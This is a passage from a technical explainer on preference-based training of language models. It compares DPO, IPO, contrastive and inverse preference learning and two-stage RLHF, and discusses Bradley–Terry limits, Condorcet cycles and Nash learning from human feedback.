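Equal values of β and τ are not equally strict, because β weighs the penalty against a reward and τ weighs it against a probability. The important difference is in the last two rows. DPO with β = 5 stays fairly close to the reference policy up to 99%, then jumps to certainty at 100%, while IPO barely changes.

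Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on sampled comparisons. One experiment used three possible answers and three comparisons that ranked them consistently. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always gave the top answer, however strong the penalty for departing from the reference policy, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. These experiments show the mechanism clearly, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models for future work.

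If each pair appears only once in the data, IPO's loss pulls every pair towards the same gap, whether the preferred answer was slightly better or far better. The policy can learn how much better an answer is only from other comparisons, for example if the far better answer, or others like it, also beat many more alternatives.

### What a ratio leaves open

Both losses depend only on the gap between two log-ratios. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and the rejected answer a probability of 0.2 each. Training could raise the preferred answer to 0.4 and leave the rejected one at 0.2. It could also lower the preferred answer to 0.1 and the rejected one to 0.05. The gap is ln 2 in both cases, so the loss is the same, but in the second case the model has become less likely to give the preferred answer.

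According to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), several groups have seen DPO lower the probabilities of both answers in a comparison during training. The paper gives an example in which every answer in the dataset loses probability to answers that nobody has compared. This happens in the example because the policy must come from a restricted set, in which changes that fit the comparisons also raise the implicit reward of answers outside the data.

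IPO doesn't remove this freedom. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss keeps the ratio between two answers' probabilities near the reference policy's ratio, but doesn't keep the whole policy near the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives three answers equal probability, and people have compared only the first two, preferring the first. With τ = 0.5, IPO's loss is lowest when the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33 satisfy this, and so do 0.027, 0.01 and 0.963, but only the first set is close to the reference policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's loss has a single best policy if the compared answers cover everything the reference policy can produce, which no dataset of language-model responses does.

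### Clips that start in different places

For a language model, the whole response can count as one action, and both responses start from the same prompt, so the β ln Z terms cancel. A robot clip contains many actions, and two clips may begin in different states, so the terms don't cancel.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by assuming that the expert's preference depends on the regret in each clip rather than the total reward. It measures regret with the optimal advantage A*(s, a), which is how much worse action a is in state s than acting optimally from there. Suppose a van earns a reward only on arrival. Two clips that end before arrival have the same total reward, even if one van drove towards the customer and the other drove away. The clip of the van driving away has more regret, and most people would prefer the other clip.

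*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes the regret model and finds that it did better than total reward in many tests with human preferences. The paper also proves that unlimited answers from an expert who follows the regret model are enough to identify the optimal policies, while answers based on total reward may not be. The model makes the demanding assumption that the rater knows what good behaviour would have looked like from each state in the clip.

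Contrastive preference learning then replaces the advantage with the policy. It assumes that the agent receives a bonus for acting randomly, with strength α. Under that assumption,

A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a|s)

There is no Z term to remove, because the optimal advantage already compares each action with the best the agent could do in that state. The probability of preferring the first clip is the logistic function of the difference

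α Σₜ γᵗ ln π(aₜ|sₜ) for the first clip − α Σₜ γᵗ ln π(aₜ|sₜ) for the second

where γ is the discount factor. Training adjusts the policy to fit the expert's answers. Suppose α and γ are both 1. In one clip, the van makes two turns that the policy chooses with probability 0.8 each. In the other, it makes one turn with probability 0.8 and one with probability 0.2. The products are 0.64 and 0.16, so the predicted chance of preferring the first clip is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8. The clips can start in different places, because each action counts only against the alternatives in its own state. Wirth and colleagues had suggested using the advantage for such clips, but saw that the agent would have to estimate the value of each start. Here it learns no separate values.

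Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of their method in which each clip is a single action and both clips start in the same state. Their method shares DPO's weakness with unseen actions, which they reduce by multiplying the rejected clip's total log-probability by a number λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5 and training raises both clips' totals from −5 to −4, the difference between the totals stays at 0 without λ but rises from −2.5 to −2 with it. Making the actions in the data more likely therefore lowers the loss.

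### Results on simulated robots

The main experiments covered six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. For each task, Hejna and colleagues recorded 2,500 episodes from policies that succeeded about half the time and cut them into clips of 64 steps. A program labelled comparisons between clips by estimated regret. The main baseline learned a reward from the same comparisons and then trained a policy on it with offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded behaviour.

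| What the agent observes | Comparisons | Contrastive preference learning against the competitor |
|---|---|---|
| positions and other state readings | one for every two clips | better on 5 of 6 tasks |
| camera images | every pair of clips | better on 4 of 6 tasks, with one tie |
| camera images | one for every two clips | about the same on most tasks |

On images, contrastive preference learning trained in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for its competitor. The labels followed the regret model, which contrastive preference learning assumes. Hejna and colleagues argue that such labels should help the competitor too, because the advantage gives more guidance than the original reward.

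Results with human answers were mixed. Hejna and colleagues tested the method on four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons. It scored 109 on one hopping dataset, where the same competitor scored 89, but only 48 on one walking dataset, where the competitor scored 72. They suspect that the single person who labelled the walking data followed fixed rules rather than judging regret. With so few comparisons, they also had to train a model to predict which of two clips the person would prefer, and use it to label more pairs, so this version did learn a surrogate for the expert first.

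### Learning values without a reward network

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, replace the reward with a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning computes Q from the rewards, and this method recovers the rewards from Q:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

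where V(s′) is the value of the next state. If taking a certain road means that the van can expect to arrive in 12 minutes, and the next junction is 9 minutes from the customer, the road itself must cost 3 minutes. Hejna and Sadigh put these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry model and train Q until they fit the comparisons. They alternate this with updates that move the values towards those of the optimal policy.

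Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which of two equally long clips is preferred, but it changes Q, which could keep rising during training. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty for large implied rewards. Without it, the score on one hopping dataset fell from 74 to 10.

The inverse preference learning paper compares its method with several that learn a reward first, using eight datasets of human preferences. Against its own version of a simple, standard reward model, it reports the same or better performance on six datasets, but it seems to count results within about 5% as equal, since the method's average score was higher on only two. The method did better on five datasets than the published results of Preference Transformer, a larger model that judges each step in the light of earlier ones. It used less than a tenth of Preference Transformer's parameters, but only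 about 20% fewer than the simple reward model. Its results also varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8, compared with 8.2 for the simple reward model and 9.1 for Preference Transformer.

| Method | What replaces the reward | What the comparisons train |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × the log-ratio to the reference policy | the policy |
| Contrastive preference learning | α × the log-probability of each action (as an advantage) | the policy |
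| Inverse preference learning | Q minus the discounted value of the next state | the Q-function |

Under the 2017 division, inverse preference learning learns a utility, because it learns a Q-function, which gives a numerical score to each action in each state, and the agent still has to derive a policy from those scores. This holds even though the method reduces to DPO when each clip is a single action. Hejna and Sadigh's paper is subtitled "Preference-based RL without a Reward Function", which is accurate in that none of the networks they train is a reward function.

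## When does training a separate reward model give a better policy?

Two-stage RLHF and DPO pursue the same objective and learn from the same comparisons. With unlimited comparisons, they also reach the same policy if both model classes are realizable, meaning that the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy network can represent the best policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* and work out what happens when either class is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent its target.

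*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves another version, which holds for any number of comparisons, however unrepresentative they are. It requires that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same scores, where a policy's score for a response is its log-probability. The basic proof leaves out the reference policy, and with one, the policy class must again contain the optimum. Both results also assume that training finds the exact optimum.

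### When one of the networks is too limited

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the middle of the road. The van can pass it on the left, pass it on the right or drive straight into it. Passing on either side has a true reward of 1, and hitting it has a reward of 0. The reference policy chooses each option a third of the time, and β is 0.1.

If neither network is restricted, both methods learn to pass on the left about half the time and on the right about half the time. After the KL penalty, this policy's value is 0.96, the highest any policy can achieve.

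The policy now has only one parameter, θ, and chooses right, left and straight on with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1 respectively. Raising θ makes right more likely and lowering it makes left more likely, but no value of θ makes both more likely than straight on.

Two-stage RLHF works well here. The reward model learns that both sides are worth 1 more than the middle, and reinforcement learning then turns the dial so far one way that the van almost never hits the tree. The policy is worth 0.89, slightly less than the maximum, because always choosing the same side incurs a larger KL penalty.

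DPO fits the dial, θ, directly to the comparisons. Right is preferred to straight ahead in 73% of comparisons, which pushes θ up. Left is preferred to straight ahead equally often, which pushes θ down by the same amount. The loss is therefore lowest at θ = 0, where the van hits the tree a third of the time.

The result reverses if the restriction applies to the reward model instead. Suppose the reward for going straight on must be the average of the rewards for left and right. The comparisons cancel out again, so the model gives all three options the same reward and reinforcement learning returns the reference policy. DPO, with no restriction on the policy, finds the best policy.

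| Restricted network | Value with two-stage RLHF | Value with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| policy | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| reward model | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| both, in the same way | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The example follows a construction from Shi and colleagues' proofs. They show that the pattern holds generally when comparisons are unlimited. Two-stage RLHF is never worse than DPO if only the policy class is misspecified, and DPO is never worse than two-stage RLHF if only the reward class is misspecified. If both classes are misspecified in the same way, the two methods perform equally well, and if one class is more flexible than the other, either method can give the better policy.

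Two-stage RLHF has the advantage when the policy class is too limited to include the optimal policy, because it optimizes the policy against a learned estimate of each outcome's reward. DPO instead fits the policy to the preference rates, and the policy that fits them best may not earn the most reward.

Online DPO, which trains on comparisons between the current policy's own responses, doesn't always solve this problem. When the policy is too limited but the reward model isn't, online DPO never beats two-stage RLHF, and Shi and colleagues construct a case in which it does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme called PILAF. PILAF compares pairs of the policy's own responses, and also pairs with one response from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference and one from a version pulled back towards it.

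However, online DPO can do better than both other methods when the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way. A limited model can't score every response correctly, and training it on old comparisons makes it less accurate on the improved policy's responses because it also has to fit responses that the policy no longer gives.

### Why a policy may be harder to learn than a reward

Whether a separate reward model helps therefore depends partly on which network is more likely to be too limited. In Swamy and colleagues' example of a maze, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to output the right move from every square.

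In a language model, a similar difference arises because the policy chooses one token at a time. Suppose that after a certain first word, the reference model goes on to give a good response with reward 1 half the time and a bad one with reward 0 otherwise. With β = 1, the correct value for that first word is

ln(0.5 × e¹ + 0.5 × e⁰) ≈ 0.62

If the reference model finished well 90% of the time, the value would be 0.93. The policy must learn these values for every possible beginning, and they depend on how the reference model tends to continue, whereas the reward model only has to score finished responses 1 or 0.

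Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. This may help explain why InstructGPT could use a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. But a reward model much smaller than the policy may be too limited to represent what people want, and DPO could then give a better policy.

### How many comparisons does each method need?

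With limited data, even a sufficiently flexible model will contain errors. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared the two methods in a simplified setting, where the reward is a weighted sum of features and the policy's log-probabilities are too, apart from the normalising term. If the reward has d_R weights, the policy has d_P and there are n comparisons, the resulting loss of reward is of the order of

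√(d_R / n) for two-stage RLHF and d_P / (βn) for DPO

Each method also loses some reward to the KL penalty, and this loss grows with β. Suppose both models have 100 weights and β is 0.1. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the cost of the penalty, the formulas give:

| Comparisons | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Only the way the numbers change is meaningful, and they are not predictions. DPO's error falls faster as data accumulates, but DPO has less freedom in choosing β. Lowering β reduces the error from the penalty but increases DPO's error from limited data. In this theory, two-stage RLHF can remove the penalty by setting β to 0, although in practice that would risk over-optimisation. With the best β for DPO, its error is of order √(d_P / n), so the comparison depends mainly on which model has fewer weights.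 For a delivery van, the reward might need only two weights, for speed and smoothness, while the policy might need many to deal with different junctions.

Nika and colleagues also suggest that two-stage RLHF has the smaller error when there are fewer comparisons than weights, which they say is usual for language models. I don't think their formulas support much of a conclusion in that case. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1, but both formulas exceed 1, ignoring constants, when there are fewer comparisons than weights and β is at most 1.

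Their results for a misspecified reward match the fallen tree example. Two-stage RLHF has an error that more comparisons can't remove. DPO can reduce the corresponding error by lowering β as the data grows, if its policy class is flexible enough.

Shi and colleagues construct a task in which DPO needs more data than training a reward model, even though the reward model and the policy both have d weights for the first token. A response has two tokens, and the reward from the first depends on only k of its d features, with k much smaller than d. Reward-model training can therefore search for a solution in which most weights are zero. The policy's weights for the first token must also reflect the reward that the second token is likely to add, which can depend on all d features.

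Error here is the average squared mistake in the estimated reward difference between two compared responses. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while the reward model can achieve about (k log d)/n. If d is 1,000, k is 10 and n is a million, these bounds are 0.001 for DPO and 0.00007 for the reward model, using natural logarithms and omitting constants. The ratio is about 14, but the omitted constants could make the real ratio larger or smaller.

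The gap may also be smaller with more realistic values. According to Liu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model represents each response with 4,096 features. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that a reward model can be effective using 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. At 5%, k is about 205, and the ratio falls to about 2.4.

The theorem has other limits. The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of order d², which is about 17 million comparisons for 4,096 features. The rate of k log d/n comes from searching for the best small set of features, which is generally impractical when there are many features to choose from. Shi and colleagues give a practical alternative that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. Its guaranteed error is of order √(k log d / n), which is 0.008 with a million comparisons in the example above, worse than the 0.001 for DPO. The practical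 method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't prove that it beats DPO.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. It assumes that people tend to prefer whichever response an ideal language model would be more likely to give, and aims to recover that model rather than maximise a reward. The paper proves that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n both for a method resembling DPO and for one resembling two-stage RLHF. It claims a better guarantee for the second method, and presents this as the first theoretical confirmation that such methods outperform DPO. Since both errors shrink at the same rate, the advantage must lie in the other factors in the bounds, such as how well the data covers the responses that matter. The analysis assumes that the policy class contains the ideal model, so it doesn't address policy classes too limited to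 include it.

### Reward model, fresh samples or optimiser?

Early experiments gave conflicting results. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO could beat proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage to PPO's weak reward model, which started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three passes through the data.

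Shi and colleagues describe two 2024 studies that favoured PPO over DPO. Xu and colleagues found PPO stronger with Llama models on safety and programming tasks when the reward signal was perfect. Large batches and a slowly updated reference policy also helped PPO. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO could beat DPO with Tulu 2 models if the reward model was good. These results fit the theory, but the perfect reward signal in Xu and colleagues' comparison removes the hardest part of two-stage RLHF, learning the reward from comparisons.

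Comparing PPO with ordinary DPO also doesn't isolate the effect of a separate reward model, because PPO trains on fresh responses from the current policy and updates the policy with a different algorithm. Researchers use the term "online DPO" for methods with and without a reward model, which makes the effects of these differences harder to tell apart.

| Method | Separate reward model | Fresh responses | Who or what judges the fresh responses | How the policy learns |
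|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | no | no | – | DPO loss |
| Online DPO as Shi and colleagues analyse it | no | yes | the expert | DPO loss |
| Online DPO as Swamy and colleagues test it | yes | yes | the reward model | DPO loss |
| Standard two-stage RLHF | yes | yes | the reward model | PPO or another reinforcement learning algorithm |

Swamy and colleagues removed the difference in optimisers by using the DPO loss throughout. They trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same existing set of human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the final summaries.

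Online DPO did clearly better than ordinary DPO with the same number of training steps. It also improved a policy already trained with DPO more than a second pass of ordinary DPO did. Its advantage in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points across the dataset sizes tested. Both methods used the same optimiser with the same settings, so the optimiser can't explain the difference.

The reward model labels the fresh summaries using only what it learned from the original comparisons, so the labels add no new human judgements. In principle, the policy could have learned as much directly from those comparisons, so Swamy and colleagues looked for another reason why the extra stage helped.

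One possibility is that additional examples make training easier even if they add no information, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier when the original ones already determine the solution. When the researchers tested this by adding prompts from another dataset, nearly tripling the number of training pairs, the win rate barely changed.

Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. The original comparisons used summaries from many policies, so the researchers repeated the experiment with summaries from the starting model alone and had GPT-4o choose the winners. Online DPO still improved the DPO-trained policy, but online DPO from the starting model only roughly matched ordinary DPO.

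For the second result, the new summaries came from the same model as the old ones, so the main change was the judge, and replacing GPT-4o with a reward model brought no clear benefit. The gain appeared when the summaries came from a better policy. In this experiment at least, the advantage seems to have come from combining a reward model with fresh responses from that policy, not from the reward model alone.

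### Is judging simpler than producing?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary may be simpler than writing one. If so, the reward model can learn a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only for a policy that does well by that rule. DPO searches through all the policies its network can represent, including many that would not do well by any simple rule.

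They prove that DPO-style training would give the same result as two-stage RLHF if it restricted its search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The proof assumes that the restricted classes contain the solutions. However, they know of no convenient way to impose this restriction without learning the reward first.

This could explain why networks of the same size, trained on the same data, learn rewards better than they learn policies. In the experiments, an ordinary reward model predicted unseen comparisons better than one that scored a summary by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Including the reference policy, as DPO does, reduced accuracy further. The models ranked in the same order when each was used to pick the best of many sampled summaries.

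Another experiment tested whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's size, and much larger ones were not noticeably better. This result is expected if the reward is fairly simple, but it could also mean that the comparisons were too few or too noisy for a larger model to learn more.

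They then changed the task in two ways that should remove the advantage:

- The models wrote summaries of only two words, so that producing a summary would be about as simple as judging one. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons. Online DPO improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
- The researchers replaced human judgement with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a summary written by a person. A judge would need to know the human summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly.

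Both results match the prediction, but other explanations are possible. When the policy had only two words to choose, the original pairs may already have covered most of the good summaries, so fresh samples could add little. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had no access to the human summary of a new post, so its rankings may have been too poor to help. A stronger test would change how hard it is to judge a response without changing how well the data covers the possible responses.

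Shi and colleagues support the explanation with their two-token example, where the reward is simple but the policy is not. They add, however, that when both networks are limited in the same way, learning a reward first gives no advantage with unlimited data, and online DPO with new human comparisons can do better than either method.

### Weakening each network on purpose

Shi and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-2 Large, using a dataset of comparisons about safety and helpfulness. An existing model that scores harmlessness served as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They ran each experiment three times.

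| Reward model | Policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| strong | weak | two-stage RLHF |
| weak | strong | online DPO |
| weak | weak | online DPO |

When both networks were strong, two-stage RLHF's advantage became clearer as the researchers increased the reward multiplier from 0.4 to 1 to 4. This also fits their theory, because online DPO's loss approximates the true objective less closely when reward differences are large.

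These experiments support the predictions, but they used the true reward as the strong reward model instead of learning one from comparisons. They therefore show how much a perfect reward model can help a limited policy, but they don't test whether developers can obtain one.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues compared how well a separate reward model and DPO learned the reward from between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. They trained one set of models on judgements of which response was better and another on judgements of which was safer. In both cases, the separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward when data was scarce. They also cite a later, larger study by Razin and colleagues, which found that DPO learned rewards less well across models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

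### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can over-optimise even without a separate reward model, because its implicit reward can also be wrong about responses that nobody has compared. Shi and colleagues report that Xu's group found DPO could learn biased policies that exploit such responses.

How serious this is depends on coverage, meaning how often the training data includes responses the policy might give. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) measures coverage by the average ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability in the data. In the earlier summarisation example, the reference model gave a good summary 39% of the time and a string of copied phrases 1% of the time. If the reference model also produced the training data, a policy that always gives the good summary has a ratio of 1/0.39, or about 2.6, while one that always gives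 the copied phrases has a ratio of 1/0.01, or 100.

Raheja and Pochhi describe a 2024 result by Song and colleagues. DPO is guaranteed to produce a good policy only if the data cover every policy it might choose, including the one that copies phrases, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy. Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to online methods' ability to keep the policy close to the reference. These methods calculate the KL penalty on responses the policy generates, so they penalize a policy that starts copying phrases, whereas DPO's loss contains only the responses in its dataset. Raheja and Pochhi's own explanation, that online methods can explore, is less convincing because exploring with a fixed reward model doesn't reveal what people think of new responses.

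Several methods therefore add a penalty to direct training. HyPO, from Song and colleagues, applies DPO's loss to the recorded comparisons and calculates a KL penalty on fresh responses. It needs no reward model, because the penalty depends only on the probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign to those responses. *Beyond RLHF* also adds an explicit KL penalty to its DPO-like method, partly because DPO can converge to a degenerate policy if the network is flexible enough.

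Such penalties probably solve only part of the problem. Swamy and colleagues report that in earlier studies, adding a KL penalty to DPO didn't completely close the gap with online methods. They also note that SimPO, a direct method, does well on several benchmarks without any reference policy, so staying close to the reference can't fully explain good performance.

### What developers use

Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey still describes the two-stage pipeline as standard for language models and DPO as the best-known alternative. Swamy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most capable models almost always used two stages, citing reports on GPT-4 and Llama 3 among others. Newer models have replaced those models, and neither paper reports how many developers use each method.

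They also mention that the reasoning models o1, from OpenAI, and R1, from DeepSeek, learned through reinforcement learning on their own responses. This supports training on fresh samples more than it supports learning a reward model from comparisons, because reasoning training can use rewards calculated by fixed rules.

Two-stage RLHF also has practical drawbacks. Raheja and Pochhi describe PPO as unstable and sensitive to its settings, and say it requires several copies of the model. DPO avoids much of this, so it is attractive when computing power is limited or when existing comparisons already cover the kinds of response developers want.

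Iterative DPO is a compromise in which developers train a policy with DPO, use it to generate new responses, obtain comparisons between those responses and train again. If people make the new comparisons, each round adds information about the policy's current behaviour but takes more of their time. Using a reward model to make the comparisons takes much less of people's time, but any mistakes the model learned from the original comparisons will carry over into every round.

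## What happens when no utility function fits the preferences?

Two-stage RLHF and DPO both assume that people's answers come from a utility function. Some preferences don't fit any utility function, and in those cases even a much larger network doesn't help.

### What a utility requires

A utility function U represents an expert's preferences over trajectories if U(x) is higher than U(y) whenever the expert prefers x to y, and the two are equal whenever the expert is indifferent. Such a function can exist only if the preferences are transitive, so Wirth and colleagues aren't quite right to remark that one always exists if no two trajectories are incomparable. If the expert prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, every pair is comparable, but U(x) would have to be higher than itself.

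For a finite set of options, comparability and transitivity guarantee that some utility function fits the preferences. Let U(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, including x itself. If the expert prefers x to y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as every option counted in U(y). U(x) also counts x, which U(y) does not, so U(x) is higher than U(y). This covers language-model responses up to any fixed length, because there are finitely many of them.

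Uncountable sets, such as all the points on a continuous scale, need a further condition. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954 with preferences like those of an expert who puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. Suppose both can take any value between 0 and 1. At each level of safety, the fastest route needs a higher utility than the slowest, so each level takes up an interval of the number line, and no two intervals overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, but there are more levels of safety than fractions, so the intervals can't all fit. Debreu's further condition was continuity, which means that a strict preference still holds after any small enough change to either option. The expert's preferences aren't continuous, because the slightest loss of safety outweighs any gain in speed.

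Wirth and colleagues support their remark by citing von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem concerns a utility function whose expected value ranks gambles. An agent that maximises expected utility needs this stronger kind of function, which exists only if the expert's preferences between gambles are also consistent. For example, an expert who prefers one gamble to another must still prefer it after both are mixed with a third in the same proportion.

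### Three consistent people

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose three people rank three responses.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

Two of the three people prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, so no utility function can represent them, even though one can represent each person's own preferences.

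Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that for a finite set of responses with no tied votes, some reward function ranks every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Checking for cycles of three is enough, because in any longer cycle, some three of the responses also form a cycle. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

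### When a utility exists but the Bradley–Terry model misses it

Preferences without cycles can still violate the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose people compare a short answer, a long one, and the same long answer with an obvious mistake. Slightly more than half prefer the short answer to either long one, and nearly everyone prefers the long answer without the mistake to the one with it.

| Pair | Share of people who prefer the first | Share predicted by the fitted model |
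|---|---|---|
| a and b | 55% | 39% |
| a and c | 55% | 71% |
| b and c | 95% | 79% |

Answer a beats both b and c, and b beats c, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 would put every pair in the right order. But the Bradley–Terry model also requires the log-odds to add up. Since a beats b 55% of the time and b beats c 95% of the time, a should beat c about 96% of the time. The actual figure is 55%, so no utilities fit all three percentages. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting utilities are 1.33 for b, 0.89 for a and 0 for c, which ranks b first even though most people prefer a to b.

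The reason is that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry utility reproduces each option's average win probability against the options in the data, as Munos, Valko and colleagues prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Here b's win probabilities add up to 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40, while a's add up to 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the general rule that the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative.

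The result therefore depends on which alternatives are in the data. Without c, the model would rank a first. If the responses for each comparison come from a common pool, the model ranks b first once c makes up more than a ninth of that pool. Developers could change which answer the model favours just by including more bad versions of one answer.

A high Borda score is a reasonable goal because it favours responses that many people find acceptable. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 individual comparisons and blue wins 6, so red has the higher Borda score, although a majority likes blue best. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. The answers about length are harder to defend, because b leads only because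 of comparisons with c, a response that nobody needs to see.

DPO has the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, with unlimited data, the ratios of DPO's policy to the reference policy follow the Borda order. IPO has the problem too, because its objective is the Borda score.

### Can a different fit repair the utility?

Since the preferences about length contain no cycle, developers could keep a utility function and change how they fit it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a system of constraints for a linear reward. If one option beats all the others, any reward that satisfies the constraints ranks it first. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy found that suitable weights on the comparisons can also make the Bradley–Terry loss respect majorities.

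The same paper reports a more reassuring result by Xiao and colleagues, that ordinary RLHF respects majorities if only one person judges each pair. But each recorded "majority" is then a single vote. In the example, 45% of such votes would favour b over a, so the utility could fit the data without matching the population's majority preference.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so developers could train it with ordinary classifiers instead of the Bradley-Terry model. The right order is enough for picking the best of several responses, but a policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the differences between rewards. If the preferences form a cycle, no reward model can match them all, however it is trained.

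### A policy that no other policy beats

The other approach is to learn a preference model, which here outputs P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. It can represent cyclic preferences, and in the ideal case it doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data it is still more accurate for common kinds of pairs.

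With no utility to maximise, the agent needs another definition of the best policy. Munos and colleagues choose

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the win probability of π against π′. In other words, π* does as well as possible against its most dangerous opponent. It can be pictured as a game in which two players each pick a policy and each wants to produce the response that people prefer. Both have the same choices, so neither can guarantee winning more than half the time, and π* guarantees exactly half. When both play π*, neither can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

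In the three-person cycle, the Nash policy gives each of x, y and z a third of the time. Against this policy, x ties with itself, beats y with probability 2/3 and beats z with probability 1/3, for an average of 1/2. y and z also average 1/2, so no policy can beat the Nash policy more than half the time.

In the example about length, the Nash policy always gives a, because any policy that sometimes gives b or c loses to it. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that if one response beats every other, always giving that response is the only Nash policy, even if the remaining responses form a cycle.

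The KL penalty softens both approaches. For Nash learning, it leads to a single equilibrium satisfying

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π*) / τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. This resembles the solution for IPO, except that responses compete against the policy itself instead of a fixed one. The table assumes that the reference policy gives each of the three answers equal probability.

| Method | a (short) | b (long) | c (long, with a mistake) |
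|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fitted utility, no penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two-stage RLHF or DPO, β = 0.5 | 28% | 67% | 5% |
| Nash policy, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash policy, τ = 0.1 | 54% | 41% | 5% |

### Does the Nash policy protect minorities?

Munos and colleagues argue that their solution reflects the diversity of human preferences better than a reward does. For example, suppose the three people in the cycle stand for groups that make up 34%, 33% and 33% of a population. The fitted utility is then very slightly higher for x than for y or z, so an agent that maximises it without a penalty always gives x. If the second group grows to 34% and the first shrinks to 33%, the agent switches entirely to y. The Nash policy changes only slightly, from giving x, y and z with probabilities of 34%, 32% and 34% to giving them with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%.

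However, two-stage RLHF normally includes a penalty for departing from the reference policy. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, it would produce x 38% of the time, y 33% and z 29%. Most of the contrast disappears because the utilities are almost equal.

The Nash policy does not always produce variety either. In the example about length, the version without a penalty gives everyone the short answer, although 45% of people prefer the long one. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the unpenalised Nash policy gives more than one response exactly when no single response beats all the others. A response that beats each of the others by even a bare majority is therefore the only one the policy gives.

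### Training by playing against a mixture

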